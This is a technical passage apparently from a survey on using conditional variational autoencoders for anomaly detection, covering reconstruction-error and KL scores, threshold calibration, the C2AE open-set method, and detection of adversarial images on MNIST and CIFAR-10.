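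The need to limit computation has sometimes determined which anomaly score is used. CMS, a detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, uses a VAE called AXOL1TL to help decide in real time which collisions to record. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) describes a version that ran only the encoder and used the sum of the squares of the eight code means as its score. This sum is twice the part of the KL term that depends on the means. In 2025 CMS switched to the squared reconstruction error, according to Giacalone's *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (2026). At the same recording rate, the new version detected a larger share of events for most benchmark signals. But it also had an additional feature extractor, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the score.

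Even an exact $\log p(x \mid y)$ would not settle what counts as an anomaly. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that densities change when the same data are described in different coordinates. If $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, its density is the same at 0.1 and 0.9. If we record $x^2$ instead, the point that was at 0.1 has nine times the density of the point that was at 0.9. Squared error has a similar weakness, since rescaling a feature changes its weight in the sum.

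An input can have high density without being typical. A standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, yet nearly all its samples lie about 28 units away. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether an input's likelihood is close to the likelihoods of normal inputs, so an unusually high value can also count as suspicious.

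### What else changes the error

Some classes are harder to reconstruct than others. *ARES* (2022) found that for an autoencoder trained on several classes, an error of 0.06 would be high for class 1 or 9 but low for class 2 or 8. Errors also varied between regions within a class, and a test input tended to have a high error when its nearest training examples in latent space did. *ARES* therefore compares each error with the errors of those neighbours. A CVAE's label allows comparison within a class, but errors can still vary between regions of that class.

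Simple images are easy to reconstruct even if they are anomalies. For each of the ten MNIST digits, An and Cho trained a VAE on the other nine and treated that digit as the anomaly. The AUC was 0.921 when the anomaly was a 2, but only 0.136 when it was a 1, far worse than guessing. A denoising autoencoder with reconstruction error as the anomaly score did no better on the 1s, with an AUC of 0.135. An and Cho attribute this to the shape of a 1, a single vertical stroke, which the model had already learned from 4s, 7s and 9s.

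The same bias affects full likelihoods. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) attributes several detection failures to the excessive influence of an image's complexity on its likelihood, and corrects the score with an estimate of that complexity. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) tested VAEs of four sizes with MNIST digits as the anomalies. Their likelihoods had AUCs between 0.110 and 0.237, so changing the model's size did not solve the problem.

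An image's brightness and contrast also affect its score. *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (2021) trained a VAE on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and found that it gave MNIST digits higher likelihoods than clothing. In tests on simulated images, pixel intensity and contrast strongly biased the likelihoods. Contrast also affects squared error: if an image's contrast is halved and the reconstruction changes in proportion, every pixel difference is halved and the squared error falls to a quarter.

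Random noise raises the reconstruction error because a short code can store very little of it. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel adds about 0.01 to the mean squared error, whatever the image shows. A noisy photograph of a dog can therefore have a larger error than a clean photograph of something else.

The decoder also adds error. VAE reconstructions tend to be blurry, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) rejects VAEs for its detector partly because their errors are large even on normal images. Blur should cause the largest errors around sharp edges and fine texture, so a normal but detailed image can have a higher error than a smooth anomaly. *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024) describes a related problem in medical images, where error maps contain many false positives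 because no reconstruction is perfect in every pixel.

Finally, a large pixel difference does not always mean a large difference in content. If a handwritten 1 is two pixels wide and 20 high, in white on black, moving it one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels completely and gives a squared error of 40, but it is still a 1. Drawing a six-pixel bar across the top of an open 4 can turn it into a 9, so a CVAE that reconstructed this 9 as the original 4 would have a squared error of only 6.

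The same problem arises with brain scans. *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023) notes that reconstruction error may work for a large haemorrhage but perform poorly on ischaemia (tissue damage from a lack of blood), which changes the image intensity only slightly. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (Mahé, Bannier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies, most of which relied on reconstruction. The AUC for individual points in a scan ranged from about 0.58 to 0.97, and performance was typically better for large, compact lesions than for small or diffuse ones. The review does not attribute this gap to lesion type because the studies differed in many other ways.

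### Splitting the error by feature

Summing the errors can hide a problem in a single feature. Suppose an input has 100 features, each with a squared error that averages 1 after dividing by its noise variance. The total averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. A shift of five standard deviations in one feature adds about 25, which is within the ordinary variation of the total. But the largest error among 100 normal features stays below 12 about 95% of the time, so an error of 25 would stand out.

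This is why Pol, Berger and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly Detection With Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, did not rely on the average error. They wanted to monitor how often each selection rule in the CMS trigger accepted a collision. Their CVAE received the rates of the first selection stage as its condition and rebuilt the rates of the second stage, so the condition was a set of measurements and not a class label. The decoder learned a separate variance for each feature. The aim was to detect two kinds of fault:

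- **A large change in one feature.** The score was the largest single-feature error, scaled by the decoder's uncertainty and averaged over 30 draws of the code.
- **A smaller change across related features.** The score was the KL term.

The system would flag an input if either score was too high. Pol and colleagues kept the scores separate because they targeted different faults.

In a synthetic test with 100 features per input, a shift of three standard deviations counted as normal fluctuation if it affected 20 randomly chosen features, and as an anomaly if it affected 20 features with a common cause. The total size of the change could not distinguish the two cases. The KL term could help, probably because a shift across related features looks like a real but extreme value of their hidden cause, which the encoder can represent with an unusual code.

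The CVAE was better than an ordinary VAE at finding these group changes in the synthetic data. The two performed similarly on real trigger rates, but the ordinary VAE did slightly better at low false positive rates. Both tests used artificial anomalies because the operators' quality labels also covered unrelated faults.

Pol and colleagues also tested a CVAE on MNIST with the digit's class as the condition. They counted a digit as anomalous if a separate classifier had a high loss on it, which mostly picks out odd or ambiguous handwriting. The KL term was useful in the CVAE but not in an ordinary VAE, where they expected the class to take up most of the code. They also expected the KL term to rise for mislabelled digits, but it can fall instead, as in the two-line model.

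Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets*, kept a separate score for every variable and added the KL term:

$$\text{score}(x) = -\sum_{k}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_k \mid z^{(m)}) + D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $k$ runs over the variables and $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(M)}$ are draws of the code. The total estimates the negative ELBO, and its parts show which variables the model reconstructed badly. Unlike An and Cho's algorithm, this formula averages logarithms.

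The data described how people choose between car, bus and rail. Muñoz and colleagues simulated ten trips for each of 1,000 people and planted 1,000 anomalies of four types. They tested an ordinary VAE and a version with mixed effects, meaning that the decoder also received a short vector learned for each person. They compared both with simple limits on each variable and with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the average after allowing for linear correlations. When each method flagged its top 5% of trips, the results were:

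| Planted anomalies | Single-variable limits | Mahalanobis distance | VAE | VAE with mixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cost multiplied by ten | 76% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Travel time too short | 0% | 11% | 6% | 17% |
| Figures from another trip type | 0% | 3% | 14% | 28% |
| Trip belonging to another person | 4% | 4% | 1% | 48% |
| All | 20% | 29% | 30% | 48% |

The 48% is close to the maximum of 51% that any method could have caught, because the top 5% contained only about 510 trips. The mixed-effects model flagged 32 normal trips, compared with 218 for Mahalanobis distance.

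The ordinary VAE did only slightly better than Mahalanobis distance. Most of the improvement came from giving the decoder the traveller's identity, which is similar to giving a CVAE its label. In one planted case, every travel time and cost was between the 7th and 20th percentiles of the whole sample, but the rail time was far from those of the same person's other trips. A score that didn't use the traveller's identity was unlikely to flag it.

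Feature scores show where the reconstruction failed, which may differ from where the input is wrong. All features share one code, so a local defect can change the code and spoil the reconstruction elsewhere. Zhou, Deng and Wu (2020), in *Unsupervised anomaly localization using VAE and beta-VAE*, describe this problem in images.

The KL term cannot be split into per-pixel terms. *Unsupervised Anomaly Localization using Variational Auto-Encoders* (2019) instead calculates how much the KL term changes when each pixel changes slightly. For $(10, 0)$ under label A, this gradient is 9.8 for the first coordinate and zero for the second, so it correctly identifies the first as responsible. In *A Case for the Score* (2019), the KL gradient located abnormal pixels with an AUC of 0.939, compared with 0.817 for the reconstruction error. Zhou and colleagues found that its reliability depended entirely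 on the dataset and the VAE's settings.

### Better reconstruction can mean worse detection

When no anomalies are available for tuning, people often choose the model that best reconstructs normal data. Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Reconstruction-Detection Trade-off in VAE-based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, found that this can select the wrong model. They trained VAEs without class labels on 545 brain PET scans from 302 healthy people. These scans show how much sugar each part of the brain uses. They hoped a VAE would reconstruct a diseased brain as a healthy one, so that the difference between the scan and its reconstruction would reveal the affected areas.

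Since nobody has a healthy version of a real patient's scan, Senellart and colleagues took healthy scans and simulated the reduced activity typical of Alzheimer's disease, so they knew which points they had altered and what the healthy reconstruction should look like. They first trained 12 kinds of model, one for each combination of code size (20, 64 or 256 numbers) and KL weight $\beta$ (0.1, 1, 10 or 100). Models with larger codes and smaller $\beta$ reconstructed healthy scans better but detected the simulated disease less well.

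They then compared further settings, all with codes of 64 numbers. Average precision measures how well a model ranks altered points above unaltered ones, and higher is better:

| Model | Error on healthy scans (× 10⁻³) | Average precision, milder disease | Average precision, severer disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 1.14 | 48% | 79% |
| $\beta = 10$ | 1.18 | 51% | 81% |
| $\beta = 50$ | 1.26 | 56% | 82% |
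| $\beta$ cycling up to 30 | 1.20 | 56% | 83% |
| Sparse VAE | 1.20 | 56% | 85% |

Choosing $\beta$ by the lowest reconstruction error on healthy scans would have selected $\beta = 1$, which gave the worst detector in the comparison. A model with few constraints can reproduce some of the disease along with the healthy tissue.

The last two rows are the proposed remedies. Cyclical scheduling starts $\beta$ at zero, so that the model first learns to reconstruct well, and then raises it to a maximum. Training repeats this cycle three times. The Sparse VAE adds noise to each number in the code in proportion to that number's size, and learns how much noise each one can tolerate. The decoder then relies only on the numbers that help, and it has to handle codes somewhat outside the usual range. The Sparse VAE was also more consistent than the model with $\beta = 10$. Over 30 training runs with different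 random seeds, its average precision had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the other model.

Senellart and colleagues also compared the codes of healthy and altered scans. The two groups were at least ten times as far apart as two groups of healthy scans, and the models that separated them least gave the best healthy-looking reconstructions. This complicates combining the error with the KL term, because a score based on the code works better when anomalies have unusual codes, but these reconstructions improved when the codes of anomalies stayed close to normal ones.

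The remedies' advantage did not carry over to real patients. On scans from 50 healthy people and 50 people with Alzheimer's disease, every model had an AUC between 0.806 and 0.81, with no significant differences. This test gave each scan a single score, whereas the simulations tested whether the models could locate the altered points. The trade-off may therefore matter less for a CVAE that only accepts or rejects whole images.

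## Choosing the label and the threshold

A trained CVAE and an error formula do not yet make a detector. Somebody still has to decide which label to run the model with and how large an error is too large. After that, checking an input $x$ takes six steps:

1. Obtain a label $y$ for the input.
2. Encode $x$ together with $y$ and keep the mean of the code.
3. Decode that mean, again with $y$, to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
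4. Compute the reconstruction error $e$ between $x$ and $\hat{x}$.
5. Compare $e$ with a threshold $\tau$, which may depend on $y$.
6. Flag the input if $e > \tau$. Otherwise, accept it as a member of class $y$.

The choice of label determines which kinds of anomaly the detector can find, and the threshold determines how often it raises a false alarm.

### Where the label comes from

Sometimes the label is known without a classifier, as when a microphone is placed next to a particular factory pump. *ID-Conditioned Auto-Encoder for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Kapka, 2020) uses the machine's ID as the condition of an ordinary (not variational) autoencoder that detects faults from sound. The method competed in a 2020 challenge on machine sounds, in which teams that conditioned autoencoders on the ID came second and fifth, according to *Description and Discussion on DCASE2020 Challenge Task2*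 (2020). The organisers also warn that training may fail when different machines sound alike. The model then has to reconstruct a sound accurately under one ID while reconstructing nearly the same sound poorly under another.

When no label comes with the input, a classifier can predict one, as in the image detector of Kalaria and colleagues.

It is also possible to try every label and keep the smallest error. This rule asks whether the input could belong to *any* known class, which sounds like the more natural question for an anomaly detector. But it has a blind spot. In the two-line model, about 5% of normal points have a squared error above 0.038. With that threshold, three unusual inputs give the following results:

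| Input | Given label | Error under the given label | Smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5), from neither class | A | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| (1.5, 0.05), an ordinary member of A | B | 2.25 | 0.003 |
| (1.5, 0.3), an altered member of A | A | 0.090 | 0.090 |

A detector that uses the given label flags all three, whether the label came with the data or from a classifier. The smallest-error rule misses the mislabelled member of A because it also tries label A, which reconstructs the point well. With photographs, the smallest-error rule can flag a bus or a badly damaged picture of a dog, but not a cat that the classifier has called a dog. An adversarial example is usually a slightly altered member of a known class, so the rule ignores the main evidence against it, which is the large reconstruction error under the given label.

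Using the supplied label exposes errors in the records, such as a recording filed under the wrong machine, while using a predicted label exposes the classifier's errors. Either kind of error goes undetected if the model reconstructs the input well from the wrong label.

Kwiatkowska, Kalinowski and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification*, noticed the blind spot when they adapted a smallest-error method to sound. Their system had to recognise ten kinds of place, such as a metro, from recordings and reject recordings from anywhere else. They switched to using the predicted label, so a metro recording misclassified as another known place would be labelled "unknown" instead of given the wrong name. They noted that both answers are wrong, since the metro is a known place, and gave speed as their practical reason for switching. A user who wants to avoid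 silent mistakes would still prefer "unknown".

The conditioned autoencoder separated known from unknown places with an AUC of 0.855, compared with 0.687 for a threshold on the classifier's highest probability. At the chosen threshold, the autoencoder caught 70.4% of the unknown recordings, but average accuracy on the known places fell from 71.5% to 60.2%. The experiment didn't include the smallest-error rule, so it doesn't show how much the change of label rule mattered.

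Trying every label also gives an anomaly more chances to pass. Suppose that, under each of ten labels, the model had a 5% chance of reconstructing an input from an unknown class well enough to pass. If those chances were independent, the input would pass under at least one label about 40% of the time. The true figure would differ because real classes resemble each other, but adding a label can lower the smallest error and can never raise it.

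One could keep the smallest-error search and also flag any input whose best label differs from the classifier's. This would catch $(1.5, 0.05)$ with label B, but it would also cause false alarms where classes overlap. For example, $(0.05, 0.08)$ could easily come from class A, yet the model reconstructs it slightly better with label B.

### Percentiles and p-values

The simplest threshold is a percentile of the errors on normal inputs held out from training. With 1,000 held-out images, one sorts the errors from smallest to largest and sets $\tau$ to the 950th. About 5% of future normal images should then have errors above $\tau$. The exact rate depends on which images were held out. Its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 held-out images and about 2.2 with 100.

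The two-line model's 0.038 is such a threshold. Almost all of a normal point's error comes from Gaussian noise at right angles to its line, with a standard deviation of 0.1. This noise is more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean 5% of the time, so about 5% of normal points have an error above $0.196^2 \approx 0.038$.

A percentile threshold controls only the false positive rate. The number of anomalies the detector misses depends on the anomalies themselves, which the calibration set does not contain. *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (2021) illustrates this with classifiers trained on a few MNIST digits. A confidence threshold that worked when the unknown digit was a 4 did not suit an unknown 5.

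A p-value expresses the same comparison as a number for each input. Let $e_1, \dots, e_N$ be the errors of $N$ held-out normal inputs and $e$ the error of the new one. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : e_i \ge e\}}{N + 1},$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration errors at least as large as $e$. If 12 of 999 are, then $p = 13/1000 = 0.013$. The detector flags the input if $p$ is at most some level, such as 0.05. If a normal input's error is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors, the false positive rate is at most that level, whatever shape the distribution of errors has. Like the raw error, the p-value does not give the probability that the input is normal.

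Kalaria and colleagues used a rank-based p-value, but the inequality in their printed formula is reversed. The formula counts the calibration errors that are less than or equal to the new one, so a badly rebuilt image gets a $p$ near 1. However, they write that a larger $p$ means the image is more likely to be clean, and they flag images with a small $p$. Using the formula as printed would therefore flag the best-rebuilt images and pass the worst. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because the p-values they report for adversarial images are mostly close to 0.

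### Extreme value theory

Ranks cannot describe errors beyond the largest one in the calibration set. With 999 calibration errors, $p$ is never below 0.001, so a system that tolerates only one false alarm in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 of them. Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which a value exceeds a high cut-off $u$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

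$$P(e > u + t \mid e > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi t}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$ come from fitting the calibration errors above $u$. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail, so very large errors are not especially rare. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the right-hand side becomes $e^{-t/\sigma}$. Multiplying the right-hand side by the share of errors above $u$ gives the false positive rate at any threshold above $u$.

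For the two-line model, take $u = 0.038$, which 5% of normal errors exceed. They exceed it by 0.0174 on average, so with $\xi = 0$ the fitted scale is 0.0174. For a false positive rate of one in 10,000, the tail has to shrink by a further factor of 500, and the threshold is

$$\tau = 0.038 + 0.0174 \ln 500 \approx 0.146$$

The exact value is 0.151. A thousand calibration errors, about 50 of them in the tail, are enough for a rough fit of this kind but not for a rank-based threshold at that rate. However, the fit assumes that the tail keeps its shape where there are no data. Because the fit uses only the largest errors, a few damaged or mislabelled calibration images can change it considerably.

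### What to calibrate on

None of these methods works properly if the calibration errors come from the training images. Training adjusted the model to make those errors small, so new normal images tend to have larger errors. Suppose an overfitted model's training errors are 30% smaller than its errors on new data. In the two-line model, the threshold would then be 0.027 instead of 0.038, and about 10% of normal points would exceed it, twice the intended rate.

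Kalaria and colleagues calibrated on their training images. Their p-values for clean test images were nearly uniform, as they should be, so overfitting seems to have done little harm. A user can't count on that with a larger network or less data.

Calibrating with predicted labels adds the classifier's mistakes to the set of supposedly normal errors. The classifier of Kalaria and colleagues mislabelled 8.9% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images. If every misclassified image had a larger error than every correctly classified one, a threshold set to flag 5% of clean images would flag only misclassified images. It would miss the rest of them, which make up 3.9% of the test set and nearly half of the classifier's mistakes. Calibrating with true labels avoids this. The detector will then flag more than 5% of clean images, but the excess consists of images that the classifier got wrong, and flagging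 those is arguably the detector's purpose.

A single threshold for all classes is fair only if normal images have similar reconstruction errors in every class. *ARES* found that they often don't. Suppose the error exceeds 0.03 for only 5% of normal 1s, and 0.09 for only 5% of normal 8s. A shared threshold that flags 5% of all normal images would lie between the two. Most of the false alarms would then be 8s, and an anomaly labelled "1" could pass with an error well above the usual range for 1s.

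Some classes are easier to rebuild than others, and the remedy is to compare each error only with calibration errors that have the same label. This leaves fewer errors for each comparison, since 1,000 held-out images spread over ten classes give 100 per class. The smallest-error rule has the same problem because it compares raw errors across labels, which tends to favor classes that are easy to rebuild. Computing a p-value under each label and keeping the largest would put the classes on a common scale.

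### C2AE, an autoencoder trained to fail under wrong labels

*C2AE* (Oza and Patel, 2019) introduced the best-known open-set method of this family, the Class Conditioned Auto-Encoder, to reject images from unknown classes. Of the seven open-set methods that Salehi and colleagues tabulate, it is the only one whose decision score is a reconstruction error. It is not a CVAE, because its encoding is deterministic and its loss has no KL term. Unlike the detectors above, it trains on mismatched labels.

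Training has two stages. First, an encoder and a classifier learn to sort images into the known classes. Then the encoder's weights are frozen, and a decoder learns to rebuild images from the encoder's codes. The encoder never receives the label, so an image has the same code whichever label one tries.

The label enters between the encoder and the decoder. It takes the form of a vector with 1 for the chosen class and −1 for all the others. Two small networks, $H_\gamma$ and $H_\beta$, turn this vector $y$ into a scale and a shift for every number in the code $z$:

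$$z_y = H_\gamma(y) \odot z + H_\beta(y)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two lists element by element. Scaling lets the label set parts of the code to zero directly, which joining the label to the code cannot do.

During the second stage, the decoder sees each image under its true label and under a wrong one. With the true label, it should rebuild the image. With the wrong label, its target is a different image $x'$, taken from the class that the wrong label names. The loss is a weighted sum of the two distances:

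$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{match}}\| + (1-\alpha)\, \|x' - \hat{x}_{\text{mismatch}}\|$$

In their version, Kwiatkowska and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8 and used squared distances. They used silence as the target under wrong labels because they hoped a constant target would make training more stable. Kapka also used a constant target.

This training addresses the problem of a decoder that ignores its label. Suppose the code in the two-line model stores both coordinates, so that a CVAE could copy every point without using the label. Under label B, the C2AE loss trains the decoder to turn a member of A into a random member of B. The input doesn't predict which member, so the best output is B's average, $(0,0)$. The decoder comes very close to this if it multiplies the first number of the code by zero under label B and the second by zero under label A. The point $(1.5, 0.05)$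 then has a squared error of about 2.25 under label B, even though the code stores both of its coordinates.

The training examples with wrong labels all come from known classes. Oza and Patel hoped that the model would also reconstruct images from unknown classes badly, but the loss doesn't require this.

At test time, C2AE decodes the image's latent code under every known label and takes the smallest reconstruction error. If that error is below the threshold, the classifier's answer stands. Otherwise, the image counts as unknown. C2AE therefore has the blind spot described above.

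The threshold comes from extreme value theory. Oza and Patel fitted one Pareto tail to the large errors under matching labels and another to the small errors under mismatched labels, then chose the threshold that minimises

$$(1-\pi)\,P(e_{\text{match}} \ge \tau) + \pi\,P(e_{\text{mismatch}} \le \tau),$$

where $\pi$ is the assumed share of unknown inputs. (The paper prints the Pareto exponent and one of the inequalities with the wrong sign.) Using mismatched errors gives the method something that a percentile lacks, an estimate of how many anomalies will pass. The estimate is likely to be optimistic. An image from an unknown class may be easier to rebuild than a known image under a wrong label, and the detector keeps the smallest of several errors, while the fitted tail describes errors under single labels. Both tails also come from training images.

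Oza and Patel ran an ablation study on photographs of faces, starting with a threshold on a plain classifier's highest probability and adding parts until they had the full method. Kwiatkowska and colleagues concluded from the results that the automatic threshold brought no substantial gain, and set theirs by hand. The full method's advantage over the plain classifier therefore probably came from the reconstruction and the conditional training.

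### Two sets of scores for C2AE

The main tests of C2AE used splits of standard image collections. For SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10, six classes were known and four unknown. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 had four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 or 50 unknown ones from CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes. TinyImageNet had 20 known classes and 180 unknown. The AUCs below put C2AE beside plain classifiers and a recent method, SpHOR:

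| Benchmark | Plain classifier, 2018 | C2AE, original scores | C2AE, later scores | Plain classifier, 2021 | SpHOR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.922 | 0.892 | 0.971 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.895 | 0.711 | 0.936 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.816 | 0.955 | 0.810 | 0.979 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.805 | 0.937 | 0.803 | 0.965 | 0.972 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.748 | 0.581 | 0.830 | 0.841 |

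C2AE has two columns because two sets of published results conflict. In the original results, it did far better than a plain classifier of its time. *Generative-Discriminative Feature Representations for Open-Set Recognition* (Perera, Morariu and colleagues, 2020) reports lower scores that put it roughly level with that classifier. Vishal Patel co-wrote both this paper and the original C2AE paper, so a rival group's carelessness can't explain the lower scores.

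*Conditional Variational Capsule Network for Open Set Recognition* (2021) gives part of the explanation. Scores depend heavily on which classes are held out, and on CIFAR-10 they ranged from 0.77 to 0.87 across splits. Perera and colleagues also chose the unknown classes for CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 from vehicles instead of at random. But the gap on CIFAR-10 is 0.184, wider than that range, and by 2021 the code for C2AE was no longer available. Later papers have simply used one set of scores or the other. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023) repeats the original scores, while *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* uses the lower ones.

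The same capsule paper tested a model that is closer to a CVAE. It has a random code, a learned Gaussian prior for each class, and a decoder that receives the predicted class. Its encoder uses capsules, which are groups of units that jointly represent a feature. The model rejects an image when its code distribution is too far from every class's prior, so its score resembles the KL term rather than the reconstruction error. It reached an AUC of 0.835 on CIFAR-10 and 0.715 on TinyImageNet. Much of its success evidently depended on the encoder, since replacing the capsules with an ordinary layer reduced the AUC from 0.948 to 0.581 in an ablation with SVHN as the known data and CIFAR-100 images as the unknowns.

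### Where these methods stand now

The choice between the two sets of C2AE scores hardly matters for a comparison with current methods. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) showed that a well-trained plain classifier beats even the higher set on all five benchmarks in the table. The classifier's detection score is its largest logit, the raw output for a class before conversion to a probability. Computing this score takes one pass through the classifier, with no decoder and no search over labels.

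Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), in *SpHOR*, improved on this by training the classifier's features so that those of different classes point in clearly different directions. They describe reconstruction-based methods as effective but computationally demanding, and prone to fail when unknown classes resemble known ones. *Boosting Open Set Recognition Performance through Modulated Representation Learning* (2025) also trains features instead of rebuilding images, and reaches an AUC of about 0.98 on CIFAR+10.

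Class-conditional reconstruction remains competitive when the model reconstructs features, but not when a CVAE reconstructs raw pixels. *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* gives each class its own small autoencoder on top of a classifier's features. Bahavan and colleagues compared methods using CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown. This one had an AUC of 0.921, compared with 0.863 for a plain classifier and 0.932 for SpHOR.

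Unknown classes that closely resemble known ones are still hard to detect. When Bahavan and colleagues trained SpHOR on some bird species and tested it on others, the AUC was 0.92 for species unlike those in training but only 0.83 for similar ones.

A high AUC also doesn't guarantee a usable threshold, even for current methods. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) compared several scores computed from the same classifier on a benchmark of CIFAR images. A score called GHOST had an AUC of 0.951, slightly higher than the 0.937 for the classifier's highest probability. But with thresholds that let through only 1% of the unknown images, the classifier accepted and correctly classified 28% of the known images using GHOST and 64% using the highest probability.

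## Results when the anomaly is not aimed at the detector

Most anomalies are not designed to evade a detector. A failing machine or a blurred photograph involves no intent, and someone who alters an image without knowing about the detector has no reason to keep the reconstruction error low. A CVAE may still reconstruct such an input well, but only by chance. Tests on these anomalies therefore show how a detector performs under fairly favourable conditions.

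### Attacks on the classifier alone

Kalaria and colleagues ran the most direct test of a CVAE in this role in 2021. A ResNet-18 classifier predicts a label, and the encoder and decoder for that class then rebuild the image from a code of 128 numbers. The attacks had full access to the classifier but ignored the detector:

| Input | Classifier's error rate, MNIST | AUC, MNIST | Classifier's error rate, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-10 |
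|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.3% | 0.52 | 9.4% | 0.514 |
| FGSM | 90.8% | 0.99 | 40.0% | 0.91 |
| FGSM with an L2 limit | 53.3% | 0.95 | 34.2% | 0.63 |
| PGD | 82.1% | 0.974 | 99.2% | 0.78 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.98 | 100% | 0.86 |
| DeepFool | 97.3% | 0.962 | 93.9% | 0.75 |

On MNIST, the detector separated every kind of attack from clean images almost perfectly. It was much less reliable on CIFAR-10, where its AUC of 0.75 for DeepFool means that a clean photograph has a larger error than an altered one a quarter of the time.

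These AUCs probably cover only the attacks that fooled the classifier, as the paper's error histograms do. Nearly half of the L2-limited attacks on MNIST failed. If the failed attacks had been included and had looked like noisy images, the AUC could have been at most about 0.78.

The detector scored close to 0.5 on random noise, which is what guessing would score, and Kalaria and colleagues wanted this result. Noise rarely changes the classifier's answer, so the CVAE nearly always received the right label and rebuilt the image about as well as it did without noise. A camera in dim light produces noisy pictures that the classifier still gets right, and a detector that flagged them all would raise needless alarms.

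The noise was weak, though. Values drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255 add only about 0.0003 to the mean squared error. FGSM with the same limit moves every value by the full 8/255, which adds three times as much and gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.7, compared with 1.0 for the noise. Stronger noise would raise the reconstruction error even under the right label.

The L2-limited attack is a fairer comparison with the noise because its perturbations were about the same size. On MNIST the attack scored 0.95 and the noise 0.52, so the wrong label probably accounts for most of the difference. On CIFAR-10 the scores were 0.63 and 0.514. Plain FGSM fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier only slightly more often than the L2-limited attack but scored 0.91, which suggests that the score depends partly on the size of the perturbation. Size can't be the only factor, since the Carlini–Wagner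 attack is designed to find small changes and still scored 0.86. The paper doesn't explain the L2-limited attack's low score on CIFAR-10.

### Comparison with other generative detectors

Kalaria and colleagues also ran three earlier defences on MNIST. MagNet uses ordinary autoencoders, PuVAE uses a VAE, and Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. The AUCs were:

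| Input | CVAE | MagNet | PuVAE | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| FGSM | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| FGSM with an L2 limit | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| PGD | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| DeepFool | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The CVAE most clearly outperforms MagNet on DeepFool and the L2-limited attack. On the other attacks, MagNet performs about as well, although it is more prone to errors caused by noise.

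The comparison favours the CVAE more than it appears to. PuVAE was designed to clean adversarial images, and Kalaria and colleagues turned it into a detector by thresholding its reconstruction error. MagNet uses its detector for large perturbations and tries to remove small ones with a second autoencoder, which this test left out. Defense-GAN solves an optimisation problem for every image, which takes 2.8 seconds compared with 0.17 for the CVAE, so Kalaria and colleagues tested it on only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images. They did not report results for an unconditional version of their network, so the table can't show how much the label contributed.

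The paper has no such table for CIFAR-10. It describes earlier published results as mostly similar to its own, but several of the AUCs it lists for CIFAR-10 are higher. A 2020 method by Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, which examines the parts of an image that the classifier relies on, averaged 0.966. A 2016 method by Hendrycks and Gimpel reached 0.912 on an iterative attack closely related to PGD, for which the CVAE scored 0.78. The studies used different classifiers and attack settings, so the comparisons are rough, but they give no reason to think that the CVAE was the best detector available for colour photographs, even in 2021.

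### Testing the effect of the label

A better test of conditioning compares two networks that differ only in whether the decoder receives class information. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst et al., 2019) made this comparison, though its models were not CVAEs. The classifier served as the encoder, the latent code was deterministic, and training had no KL term.

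They built three models with the same number of parameters and similar accuracy on clean images:

- **Capsule network.** Each class has a capsule that outputs a list of numbers describing how that class appears in the image, such as its slant. The decoder receives the predicted class's list, with all the others set to zero.
- **Conditional CNN.** This is an ordinary convolutional network whose last hidden layer has one group of units for each class. The decoder receives only the predicted class's group.
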